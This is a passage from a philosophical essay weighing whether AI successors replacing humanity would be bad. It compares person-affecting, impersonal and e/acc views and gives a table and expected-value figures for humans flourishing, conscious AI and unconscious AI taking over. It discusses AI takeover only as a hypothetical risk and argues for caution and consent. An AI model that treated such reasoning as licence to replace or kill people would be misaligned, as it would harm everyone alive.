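If a man murders four neighbours and then raises five happy children in their house, the number of happy people goes up, but no court would count the children in his favour. The neighbours had a claim not to be killed, and later births can't satisfy it. Similarly, AI that killed everyone would wrong eight billion people even if a trillion happy machines came after them.

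Barnett accepts that replacement would be terrible for the people alive, but he weighs their deaths against AI's benefits. A person who believes in rights can object to that weighing. The objection is clear when someone intends to kill, but harder to apply to risk, because nobody could build a road or sell a medicine if imposing any chance of death on others were forbidden. The objection still puts the burden of proof on the people who would impose the risk, especially when those exposed haven't agreed to it.

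Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. On what Torres calls the equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct, so the end of humanity would not be bad at all if it came about because everyone freely decided not to have children. On the further-loss view, which Parfit and Bostrom hold, the absence of later generations is a second and much greater loss.

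Torres, a fierce critic of Silicon Valley, mostly accepts the equivalence view. Like Barnett, who wants AI to arrive faster, Torres therefore judges an AI catastrophe mainly by what it does to people now alive. For someone who holds that view strictly, it makes no moral difference whether the machines left behind are conscious, since everyone has been killed either way.

### The charge that both camps accept replacement

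Torres's main accusation is that the quarrel between e/acc and the longtermists is a "family dispute". Jacobin (2025) summarises the wider charge that many Silicon Valley leaders look forward to digital beings replacing biological humans. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres goes further and calls the traditional aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist", because the field's founders wanted safe superintelligence to reach a posthuman utopia.

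Some definitions of "humanity" are broad enough to include AI successors. Bostrom has used the word to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. Greaves and MacAskill count as human any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they aren't biological. By such definitions, machines could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction". Two people who agree that we must prevent human extinction can therefore want opposite outcomes. Ord writes that preserving humanity for ever as it is now might "squander our legacy".

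Torres is right that the leading longtermists would accept successors very unlike us, and that they rarely say so when they ask the public for support. But "pro-extinctionist" is a misleading name for this view. A person who hopes that her great-grandchildren will live for a thousand years inside computers doesn't want anyone to kill her children, and AI safety exists largely to prevent AI from killing people. Torres's own distinction applies here, since these longtermists dread a violent process of going extinct but would accept a gradual, willing change into something else.

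The strongest part of the criticism is about consent. Most people who want humanity to survive probably mean people with bodies, families and grandchildren. No start-up founder or philosopher has the authority to give up that future for a better one on their behalf.

### Survival doesn't guarantee a good future

So far, the comparison has treated a human future as the standard that machines have to meet. MacAskill questions how high that standard is in *Better Futures*, his 2025 essay series. He calculates the value of the future by multiplying the chance that we survive by how good the future will be if we do. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century but, if it survives, would achieve only 10 per cent of what it could. Its prospects are then worth 8 per cent of the best possible future. Making survival certain would raise that to 10 per cent, while making the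 surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large.

The numbers are only an illustration, but he has reasons for thinking that people could survive and still miss most of what was possible. A society that looks like a utopia to its citizens might be making one enormous moral mistake. People tolerated slavery for thousands of years and still tolerate factory farming. Another such mistake might be treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves, which Sutton argued would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* If such systems can feel, a rich human civilization that ran on trillions of them could contain more misery than happiness.

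This partly supports Barnett, because AI successors would only have to do as well as humans actually would with the universe, which may not be very well. But if very good futures are rare, machines with goals that nobody chose would have trouble reaching one too. People can at least argue about their mistakes and sometimes correct them, as they eventually did by abolishing legal slavery.

### Three futures compared

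Three hypothetical futures each last a billion years and capture the same amount of energy. In the first, humans survive and flourish. In the second, AI kills everyone and then builds a conscious, thriving civilization. In the third, AI kills everyone and nothing ever feels anything again. For simplicity, the first two each contain 10<sup>30</sup> equally good lives.

| What counts | Humans flourish | Conscious AI replaces them | Unconscious AI replaces them |
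|---|---|---|---|
| Energy captured (Verdon's measure) | full value | full value | full value |
| Intelligence and consciousness (the e/acc founders' wider aims) | full value | full value | "the absolute worst outcome" |
| Good lives, whoever lives them (impersonal standard) | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup>, with 8 billion more cut short | none |
| People now alive (person-affecting standard) | 8 billion live on | 8 billion killed | 8 billion killed |
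| The survival of humanity itself | kept | lost | lost |

On this question, the e/acc founders and the longtermists are closer to each other than either is to someone who cares about humanity for its own sake. Both would rank the second future far above the third. By the impersonal standard, the killing reduces the value of the second future by less than one part in 10<sup>20</sup>. Many people will take this as a sign that the standard leaves something out.

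Nobody deciding whether to hurry will know which of the last two futures a takeover would bring. If the two are equally likely, *w* is 0.5, and removing one percentage point of takeover risk is still worth a delay of 5 million years by the impersonal standard. By the person-affecting standard, it is worth a delay of about 16 months, whether or not the machines are conscious. So optimism about machine minds weakens the case for caution much less than accelerationists might expect, unless that optimism is close to certainty.

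The founders' own values also give them a reason to slow down. If they would regard a universe without consciousness as the worst outcome, they have to allow for the chance that they are wrong about zombies, and that AI successors would lack consciousness. Suppose that chance is 1 per cent, and that ten more years of research could halve it. If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay for that research would gain an expected 5 million years of conscious civilization, or half a per cent of the future.
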